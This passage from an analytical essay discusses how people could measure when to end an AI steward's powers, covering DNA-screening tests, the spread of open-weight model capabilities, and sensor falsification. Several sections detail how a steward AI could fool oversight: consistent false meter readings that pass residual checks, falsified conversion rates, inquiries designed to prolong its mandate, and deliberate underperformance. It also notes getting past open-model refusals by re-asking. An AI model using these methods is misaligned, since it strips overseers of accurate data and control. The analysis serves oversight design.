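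In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut about 5,500 sequences into pieces and tested four repaired screening tools on them. Two tools worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA). The third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The group cites laboratory work with harmless proteins as further reassurance that today's design tools may struggle to evade repaired software and still produce a working protein. But it expects this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

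The group tested only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole. This was reasonable, because the question was whether cutting up a recognisable sequence would hide it, but it means the results don't measure what share of all dangerous sequences the tools would catch. The choice of test set also matters if such a score is used as a tripwire, because a steward that chose the test set could produce almost any score it liked without changing the screening software.

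### What secret test orders can measure

Somebody who sends a secret test order can judge the screening by whether the DNA arrives, without trusting the provider's records or understanding its software. Even if the steward ran every screening system in the world, people could still measure how well the screening worked, as long as the steward had no part in designing the orders, sending them or recording the results.

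If the testers send n orders and screening catches them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 orders without a miss, and showing this separately for each of 38 providers would take about 11,400.

An average over all providers could be misleading, because an attacker needs only one that fails. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) explains that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set a target for 90 per cent of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. If each provider had a 10 per cent chance of failing, an attacker who approached ten of them would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that failed. But at least one of the ten would almost certainly identify the order as suspicious,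 so the protection depends largely on whether providers report such orders instead of just refusing them. A tripwire should therefore count a test order as caught only if a report reaches the authorities.

It would also help to know which check failed. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned tests for 2024 and 2025 with this in mind. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes varying both the customers and the riskiness of the sequences to learn about each stage of a provider's screening. If a plausible customer gets a dangerous sequence but an implausible customer doesn't, the sequence screening probably failed.

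All of this depends on the tests staying secret. The consortium's complaint about the influenza test was, in effect, that providers recognised the buyer and relaxed their screening. A steward that recognised the buyer would instead screen perfectly until the test was over. A steward with access to worldwide surveillance might well notice a few people setting up false companies and renting addresses. The testers would therefore have to look like ordinary customers at every stage, including the months of preparation.

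Monrad and colleagues also want enough uncertainty to remain that an attacker can't easily work out which providers might let an order through. Publishing a full table of scores would make that easy. The public could see only an overall figure while a small group of human auditors kept the details, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

A perfect score would show that screening works, but the danger could remain. There may be as many would-be attackers as before, and some may not need to order DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, says there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. The tests also cover only known dangers. Testers could always include old, well-understood pathogens, but to test for new AI designs they would need design tools that the steward hadn't supplied.

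A high score can be a reason to keep the steward if the steward runs the screening, because it shows that the steward is doing its job. The same score shows that humans could take over this part of the job if they run the screening without the steward's help. Test orders are therefore most useful for deciding when to end a single power. For example, a mandate might end the steward's authority over DNA providers once human-run screening has caught all of 300 secret test orders a year for three years in a row. The steward's other powers against pandemics would need other tests.

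### Rules in force and rules on the way

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). It will take full effect in October 2027. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screening system, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

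The policy makes two changes that directly affect independent evidence. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the previous rules. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will verify the screening systems, and NTI says NIST will also send in testers posing as attackers. Screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so for the first time one government could have close to a full count of flagged orders from the suppliers it covers.

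The coverage has large gaps. Privately funded buyers are exempt, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. But according to Gronvall, machines already in laboratories fall outside the policy, which encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing these machines.

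Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private buyers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of such a law in June 2026.

Other governments have done less. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there. Member states would audit providers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Act to be adopted in 2027. British guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. France already regulates some DNA fragments, and Edison and colleagues report that after this became widely known in 2024, many more providers serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that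 had previously turned down free ones.

International bodies supply standards and software but can't compel anyone to use them. The International Organization for Standardization published the first globally negotiated standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* states that no country has to adopt it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers free screening software and leads a group working on common standards, according to *Closing the implementation gap*.

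Of these arrangements, NIST's tests come closest to providing evidence that people could use without trusting a steward. The proposed European audits are some way behind, and the British guidance and the ISO standard don't produce any data. But NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. If its testers draw on the same list, they won't test for any sequence missing from it, and a steward that helped write the list could deliberately leave sequences out.

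NIST's independence from a steward would also depend on its budget. Its duties are subject to available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted in the same Chinese report, says it has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. An underfunded agency would be tempted to let a capable AI write and mark the tests. People would do better to pay for a separate team of human testers. The team needn't be large, since Edison and colleagues' paper covers 38 providers and has three authors.

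## The spread of dangerous capabilities as an indicator

Chip counts and DNA orders measure the materials for a catastrophe. People could also try to measure how many groups have the ability to cause one. Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the few actors who first have it to many others. With AI, this happens mainly because the compute needed for a given ability falls and because developers release finished models or somebody steals them.

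It is unclear whether the spread of dangerous capabilities should count for or against ending AI stewardship. Some people see it as the best reason to have a steward, while others think it might make a single steward unnecessary.

### Why abilities spread while the leaders pull ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of the first driver. An AI model's performance p depends on the money i that its developer spends on training compute:

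p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms become more efficient. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also reach higher performance.

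Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model that can design some weapon, and only three companies can afford it. If the cost falls by 90%, perhaps thirty can. But by then the first three, still spending $1 billion each, would have models that used to cost $10 billion. The leaders would therefore have each dangerous ability before anyone else, which gives them some time to prepare.

A lead in capability matters less where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model hardly helps. Weapons may be similar. Once a group can make a deadly virus, a rival's more capable model doesn't make anyone safer unless the rival uses it for defence.

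It is hard to say how fast compute needs are falling now, because the rates in Pilz and colleagues come mostly from image recognition. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut the cost nearly fourfold each year. For newer models, Epoch AI publishes compute estimates alongside scores on its index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train. Three months later, a version of DeepSeek's R1 matched its score with about an eighth as many. One pair of models doesn't establish a rate, though, since DeepSeek may simply have used compute more efficiently than Anthropic.

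Falling compute needs would gradually undermine any tripwire based on counting chips. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, nearly six times the cap in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose. If the compute needed to train an equally good model halved every nine months, as it did for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, developers could train one within the cap in just under two years. People would have to keep lowering the cap, and as they did, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the search for hidden data centres would be the first control to fail. Tracking new chips from the factory would work for longer.

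Releasing a model spreads its abilities much more suddenly. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the number of people with access to its abilities can jump in a day, and nobody can recall the copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users can often reverse the training that makes such models refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

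Ordinary criminals are also interested in open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to get around the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some open-weight models can run without a data centre, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year or less.

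### How far behind the followers are

There is no reliable count of the groups that could carry out a given kind of attack. Testers usually measure how far followers lag behind leaders instead. They take the score of a follower's best model and find how much earlier a leader's model first reached it.

The newest figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks and also set them loose in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used nine sets of problems in five fields, including hacking, mathematics and natural science. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats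 each model as a student with ability θ and each problem as an exam question with difficulty δ:

probability of solving the problem = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The methods produce rather different lags.

| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model against best public model, general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model against best closed model, hacking | 6–7 months |
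| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models against best closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models against best closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against best American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models against American models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |

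Part of the disagreement is about which ability to measure. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind on the general index when it came out in July 2026. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models on hacking. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, may explain the gap. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot then widened the difference on purpose by making the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at writing working exploits (programs that use a security flaw) before releasing its weights. A tripwire about hacking should therefore use a hacking test, since a general index could be wrong by months.

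The choice of test matters just as much. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. A company can pick tests its model does well on. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and some of them weren't public.

A lag of several months can look negligible when expressed as a percentage. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models is about 5 per cent of the leading models' scores, yet it is as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart.

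The lag between open and closed models grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the model it was being compared with had changed. The lag can also be too short. Epoch AI found that the best models had been gaining 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points should take about seven months to close, not the four months the lag suggests. One likely reason is that leading models improve in jumps. The first closed model to reach an open model's score has often gone well past it, and the lag doesn't count the difference.

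These figures compare public models. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Someone could also steal a private model, and the copy wouldn't appear on any chart.

### Whether AI makes a novice dangerous

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether AI models that answer questions about viruses also enable their users to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers provided a laboratory and a list of goals,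 but no instructions.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The people with AI did somewhat better on several separate tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate somewhat or raised it a lot. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

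This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but much less so about today's. The participants struggled partly because the models kept recommending the wrong DNA sequences and materials, a mistake that later models would probably make less often.

The trial was small and slow for a tripwire. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of a 6.6 per cent success rate. The results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the laboratory work ended. By then Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o3, one of the best models available when the trial began. If the trial had found a large effect, the results would have come too late to prevent the release of an equally capable model.

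### Does diffusion prolong the mandate or end it?

On Bostrom's premises, diffusion is plainly bad, because a few people in any large population will use a weapon if they have one. If N groups have the ability, each has a chance q of attacking in a given year, and defences stop a share d of attacks, then

chance of at least one successful attack = 1 − (1 − q(1 − d))^N

If q is one in a thousand and there are no defences, the chance is about 1 per cent a year with ten capable groups and about 63 per cent with a thousand. A steward that kept the number at ten would be valuable, and diffusion would be a reason to extend its mandate.

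The opposing view is that d rises too, because the AI that helps attackers also helps defenders, and a thousand groups include many hospitals, banks and governments that want to protect themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

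A single guardian could also be unnecessary if several governments had AI systems of similar strength, because they could watch one another and jointly resist any government that tried to dominate. This would help against an invasion or an identifiable rogue state, but much less against an anonymous person with a virus, whom nobody can threaten in advance.

Under the formula, if the number of capable groups rises a hundredfold, defences must cut the share of attacks that get through to a hundredth of what it was to keep the danger the same. In the example, a thousand groups would be no more dangerous than ten if defences stopped 99 per cent of attacks. The dispute therefore depends on the factual question of whether defences can improve that much, and the answer probably differs from one threat to another.

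Defenders have made gains in software security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this to more capable models and to Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering out false alarms.

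A published fix also shows attackers where the vulnerability was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built eight working exploits on its own. Epoch AI later tried this with the open-weight model GLM-5.3, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 produced one-click exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. Firefox is probably safer than it used to be once people install the latest update, but more dangerous in the days before they do.

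Defence looks harder in biology than in cybersecurity. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior AI couldn't protect people. A browser update can reach millions of computers within days, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to large numbers of people. The main reassurance for now is that a biological attack is still difficult, but the spread of dangerous capabilities would make it easier.

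### Measuring the margin between attack and defence

AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders. That suggests an indicator with two parts:

margin = L − R

L is the time between defenders first getting an AI ability and attackers getting it. R is the time defenders need, from the same starting date, to protect people against it. If L − R stays positive, defenders are putting protections in place before attackers get the ability.

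Suppose defenders get a new model in January and anyone can download an equally capable one in July, so L is six months. If a browser company needs four months to find and fix the flaws the model could exploit, and users need another month to install the fixes, R is five months and the margin is plus one month. A hospital that takes eight months to secure its equipment has a margin of minus two months. An average would hide the hospital's negative margin, so the tripwire should use the margin of the slowest defenders whose failure would be catastrophic.

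A mandate might end the steward's powers over computer security once this margin had been positive for several consecutive generations of models. R should include only defences that people can run without the steward, or the margin might turn negative as soon as the steward left.

For hacking, people could measure both parts fairly well. They can date model releases, test the models, and count the machines that still run old software. The biggest difficulty is that they learn L only after an open model has caught up. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, but it warned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Until one does, people know only that L is at least the time since that jump.

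The measurement would be poor for engineered pandemics. Laboratory trials give a rough idea of what novices can do, but there is no agreed way to measure R for a disease that doesn't exist yet. People might have to rely on expert judgement instead. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without an agreement to limit AI. (The paper has the rule backwards, and would end the agreement if it made catastrophe substantially *less* likely.) Finke also suggests asking the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems. These seem better suited to a tripwire, since people could write the list before the steward took over. For some dangers, such as a superintelligence trained in secret, there may be no defence whose speed people could measure, and the margin would be useless.

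### Who could check the result

Open-weight models have a major advantage as evidence because anyone can test them. A developer can alter or withdraw a closed model, but a downloaded copy stays the same, so sceptics can repeat a test years later on their own machines. Testing can also be cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attacks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it tested.

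Repeating a test doesn't help if the test is compromised. Once questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without a matching rise in ability. Followers then seem closer to the leaders than they are. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but then outsiders can't rerun the test. As a reasonable compromise, several independent groups could write their own secret tests and publish each one after retiring it.

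A score can also be too low. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. A model may also underperform on purpose. In the laboratory trials, if the steward supplied the AI that advised the novices, that AI could make the novices look harmless by giving them bad advice.

The most serious problem is that testers can only test models they have access to. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, and nobody outside the company could check its claims until the weights came out 11 days later. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These delays were short and sensible, but a steward with authority over dangerous models could withhold every strong one indefinitely, and the lag of open models would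 then grow by a day each day. That lag might be real and still be no reason to end the mandate, because it could collapse as soon as the steward stopped blocking releases. To find out whether it would, people would themselves need to test the unreleased models, on machines the steward didn't run, and estimate how quickly somebody would release or steal them if the steward were gone.

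## When the steward runs the sensors or selects the data

A steward that ran the instruments could falsify the readings from chip counts, test orders and tests of AI models. People usually guard against a faulty instrument by measuring related things separately and checking whether the results are consistent. Whether this also works against a steward depends on how many of the instruments it controls and whether people know which ones.

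### Checking readings against one another

Power grid operators rely on this kind of check. They can't directly observe everything they need to know about a grid, so their software estimates its condition from many meter readings, a process called state estimation. There are usually more meters than unknown quantities, so the software can partly check the readings against one another.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analyse a simplified version in which each reading is a weighted sum of the unknowns plus a small error:

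z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknowns, and e is the list of errors. H is a table of known numbers that specifies how much each unknown contributes to each reading. The software finds x̂, the values of the unknowns that best fit the readings, and then calculates Hx̂, the readings that those values would have produced. The difference between the actual and the calculated readings is the residual. Operators suspect a bad reading if

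‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

where the bars stand for the overall size of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squares) and τ is a threshold that allows for ordinary errors.

Suppose a steward's mandate ends if it runs more than half of the world's compute. One meter measures the compute the steward runs, another the compute humans run, and a third the total. The true values are 70, 30 and 100 (in invented units), so the mandate should end. The steward can try to keep the mandate from ending in several ways.

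| Meters the steward falsifies | Steward | Humans | Total | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Its own | 50 | 30 | 100 | 11.5 |
| Its own and the humans' | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Its own and the total | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| The humans' and the total | 70 | 70 | 140 | 0 |

If the steward falsifies only its own meter, the readings don't add up. If all the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is about 56.7 for the steward and 36.7 for humans, which leaves every meter off by 6.7. Meters that are normally accurate to within a unit would almost never disagree that much, so people would know something was wrong.

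If the steward falsifies two meters, the readings still add up, and the steward appears to run exactly half of the world's compute. When it reports 50 for itself, 50 for everyone else and 100 for the total, the total is true, so protecting that meter wouldn't help.

Liu and colleagues proved that this works in general. Let a be the list of changes that an attacker makes to the readings. If the original readings pass the check, the altered ones also pass whenever

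a = Hc

for some list of numbers c. Such changes are exactly what the meters would have shown if the unknowns themselves had changed by c. The best fit moves by c, and the residual stays as it was. In the third row of the table, c is −20 for the steward and +20 for humans, and a is −20, +20 and 0. The check only compares the readings with one another, so it can't distinguish a consistent lie from a real change.

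In a system with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find false readings of this kind. With three meters and two unknowns, any two meters are enough. In a large system, a tiny fraction of the meters can be enough. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that shifting one chosen quantity by a chosen amount usually required only 10 meters.

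They also explain why a human attacker would find this difficult. The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever operators take equipment out of service, and normally only the control centre has this information. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators might notice something odd. These obstacles would hardly hinder a steward that ran the instruments, since it would already have access to the meters and know how they fit together. Whether human operators noticed anything would depend on how much experience they still had after years of leaving the work to the steward.

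### Which meters to protect

If people protect any two of the three meters, they can detect a false reading on the third. For example, if the protected meters show total compute of 100 and human compute of 30, the steward is running 70, whatever its own meter reads.

Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, show that protecting a set of "basic measurements", just large enough to determine all the unknowns, is necessary and sufficient to detect every attack of the kind Liu and colleagues describe. The choice of meters matters as well as the number. If people had two protected meters and both measured the total, they would know that the world had 100 units of compute but not who ran it.

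People need at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, which could be expensive. Measuring the compute at each of a thousand sites, for example, would take a thousand protected meters. However, a tripwire on the steward's share requires only two quantities, the total and the steward's part. By the same algebra, people can leave the other meters unprotected as long as they can calculate both quantities from the protected ones.

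Even then, the steward could alter the data slightly, within the error the check tolerates. Liu and colleagues show that attackers can exploit this tolerance to do more damage. Such changes would matter most when the true value was just over the tripwire's threshold, because a change of 1 or 2 per cent could then keep the mandate in force.

All of these results assume that the readings depend on the unknowns in a known, linear way. Real power grids aren't linear, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit their attack's effect on large grids. The assumption suits the compute example better, because amounts of compute add up. But people rarely measure compute directly. They estimate it from electricity or cooling, using conversion rates that go out of date as chips improve. If the steward supplied those rates, it could falsify H instead of the readings, and people could get the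 wrong answer even if every meter worked perfectly.

### When nobody knows which sensors are sound

People might be confident that most of their sensors are sound without knowing which ones. Consider the readings 50, 30 and 100 again, and suppose people know that exactly one of them is false. If the steward's meter should read 70, the steward's share is 70 per cent. If the human meter should read 50, the share is 50 per cent, and if the total should be 80, it is 62.5 per cent. People therefore can't tell whether the tripwire should fire.

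Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, work out when the true state of a system can be recovered if up to q sensors are false and nobody knows which. For readings taken at a single moment, recovery requires that any two possible states give different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, an attacker can falsify half of those, and the readings will fit both states equally well. Recovery is therefore possible only if fewer than half of the sensors are false.

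An honest majority is necessary, but it isn't always enough. Suppose people install a second copy of each of the three meters, and the steward falsifies both meters that measure its own compute. The six readings are 50, 50, 30, 30, 100 and 100, and four of them are true. But people would see the same readings if the steward had run 50 units and somebody had falsified both human meters. People could settle the question with two meters that they knew to be sound and that measured different quantities, but having four sound meters out of six isn't enough when they don't know which four.

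Repeated readings can help if the system changes according to known rules, because a false reading also has to fit the readings before and after it. Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all systems of this kind, people can recover the truth if fewer than half the sensors are false. This probably helps little here, because nobody has a reliable equation for how the world's compute will change from month to month.

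Wei Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that one can sometimes do better, and gives an example in which four of six sensors are false. The method calculates the state from many subsets of the sensors and looks for an answer that comes up more than once. It works in the example because the false readings don't agree with one another. To defeat it, an attacker would need, among other things, to know the system and be able to choose false readings that lead to the same wrong answer. Liu considers this very hard to achieve, but it would be much easier for a steward that had built the system.

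A mandate should therefore name the sensors that people will rely on, and people should deny the steward access to them from the start. Adding sensors that the steward might have compromised is a poor substitute.

### Growth figures and night lights

Governments are often like a steward that runs its own meters. They usually produce their countries' economic growth figures, and high growth helps them stay in power. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares these figures with satellite measurements of each country's brightness at night. Light tends to increase with economic activity and is hard to fake. If autocracies exaggerate more than democracies do, the same increase in light should go with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies.

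A study of 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 found that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. At that rate, true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent.

An earlier version of the paper, Martinez (2018), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, tested whether the gap arose because autocracies grow in ways that produce less light. None of the explanations it tested, including differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the skill of the statistical office, accounted for the gap. The timing also pointed to manipulation, since the gap was larger when growth was low and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that had qualified for certain kinds of aid, the gap appeared only after they had become too rich to qualify and no longer had a reason to look poor.

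The gap also depended on whether anyone else could check the figures. It appeared in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own information, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys and trading partners' records can partly confirm. This is encouraging for tripwires because it suggests that outside evidence limits false reporting even when a government produces the official number.

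But the 35 per cent is an average over many countries and years, so it doesn't show that a particular government lied in a given year. A tripwire has to work on individual readings. Martinez also relied on satellites that the autocracies didn't control.

A government can also pressure the people who take the measurements. In an extreme case that Martinez mentions, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census after finding the results unsatisfactory. A steward wouldn't need to threaten anyone if it could get more compliant statisticians appointed.

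### Air pollution monitors in China

China provides more direct evidence because many cities changed who handled the readings, and the dates of the changes are known. The central government judged local officials partly by their cities' air quality. Local environmental bureaus collected the pollution data and passed it on without outside validation, so they could leave out very polluted hours or days or record lower numbers. From about 2012, the government connected the monitoring stations to an automatic network that sent readings to the central authorities and the public in real time.

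Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after each city's switch. Reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. Greenstone and colleagues' more detailed 2020 working paper covers 654 stations in 123 cities. The equipment that measured PM10 hadn't changed, and a satellite measure of haze showed no jump, so the air probably hadn't suddenly become dirtier.

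Only 33 of the 74 cities with sufficiently complete data had a statistically significant jump, so not every city seems to have cheated. Underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, where honest figures would have done officials the most harm. It was also concentrated in PM10, which mattered most to them because it determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. When the stations switched over, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide didn't change significantly. A tripwire would make one number matter even more than PM10 did to these officials, giving whoever controlled that number a strong reason to falsify it.

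The network also tightened its rules on missing data, raising the minimum for a daily PM10 figure from 12 hours of readings to 20. Suppose the air is at 60 for half the day and 140 for the other half, so the true average is 100. An official who can leave out 12 hours can report 60 without altering any reading. With a 20-hour minimum, the lowest possible figure is 92. Greenstone and colleagues found that the stricter rules alone couldn't explain the jump, but a tripwire should still have a rule like this, because omission is otherwise an easy way to mislead people with true data.

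Real-time transmission didn't protect the sensors themselves. Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* reports that a national oversight body became suspicious of the data from Xi'an, and officials there were then accused of covering particle sensors with cotton. After a string of such scandals, China made it a crime in December 2016 to manipulate air-quality monitors or their readings, according to Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data*.

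Whether automation makes data trustworthy depends on who controls the system. It helped in China because the central government wanted accurate readings and took control of them from local officials, who didn't. If a steward ran the network, automation would give control of the readings to the party with the strongest reason to alter them, and would remove the local staff who might notice the changes. A better model for people under a steward is the American embassy in Beijing, which began publishing hourly readings from its own monitor in 2008. Its readings were typically higher than the official figures, and they made the public doubt those figures years before the network existed.

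### An inquiry that the steward designs

A steward that decides what to investigate could also mislead people without falsifying or omitting anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to carry out but must report the full result to a judge. The judge reasons perfectly and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but the prosecutor can still win many more convictions than the facts would seem to justify.

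Their numbers also apply to a steward. Suppose people think there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger persists, and will renew the mandate only if they put the chance at 50 per cent or more. The steward proposes an inquiry that always finds signs of danger if the danger persists, but also finds them three times in seven if it has passed. In 100 cases, the results would be as follows:

| | Inquiry finds signs of danger | Inquiry finds none |
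| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger persists | 30 | 0 |
| Danger has passed | 30 | 40 |

When the inquiry finds signs of danger, the danger is real in exactly half of the cases, so people renew. This happens in 60 cases out of 100, compared with 30 if the inquiry always discovered the truth and none if there were no inquiry. Every report is true, and even people who suspected the steward of wanting to stay would have no reason to decide differently.

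An inquiry like this could look reasonable. For example, the steward might search for laboratories with the equipment to make a certain pathogen. If somebody is planning an attack, the search will find their laboratory. But it will often find laboratories when nobody is planning one too, because the same equipment has legitimate uses. An inquiry that also examined what the laboratories were doing could distinguish the two situations, so the steward wouldn't suggest it.

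More generally, if people initially put the probability of danger at p and will renew only once they put it at t or higher, a steward that designs the inquiry can win renewal with probability p/t when t is higher than p. When t is lower than p, people renew by default. Earlier, the threshold was 1 per cent when a premature ending was 99 times as bad as a needless year of stewardship. With that threshold, people who initially put the probability of danger at 30 per cent would already renew, so the steward would do best to propose an inquiry that discovers nothing.

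With this kind of manipulation, people never end the mandate too early, because the danger has passed whenever the inquiry in the table finds no signs of it. But they fail to end the mandate in 30 of the 70 cases where they should.

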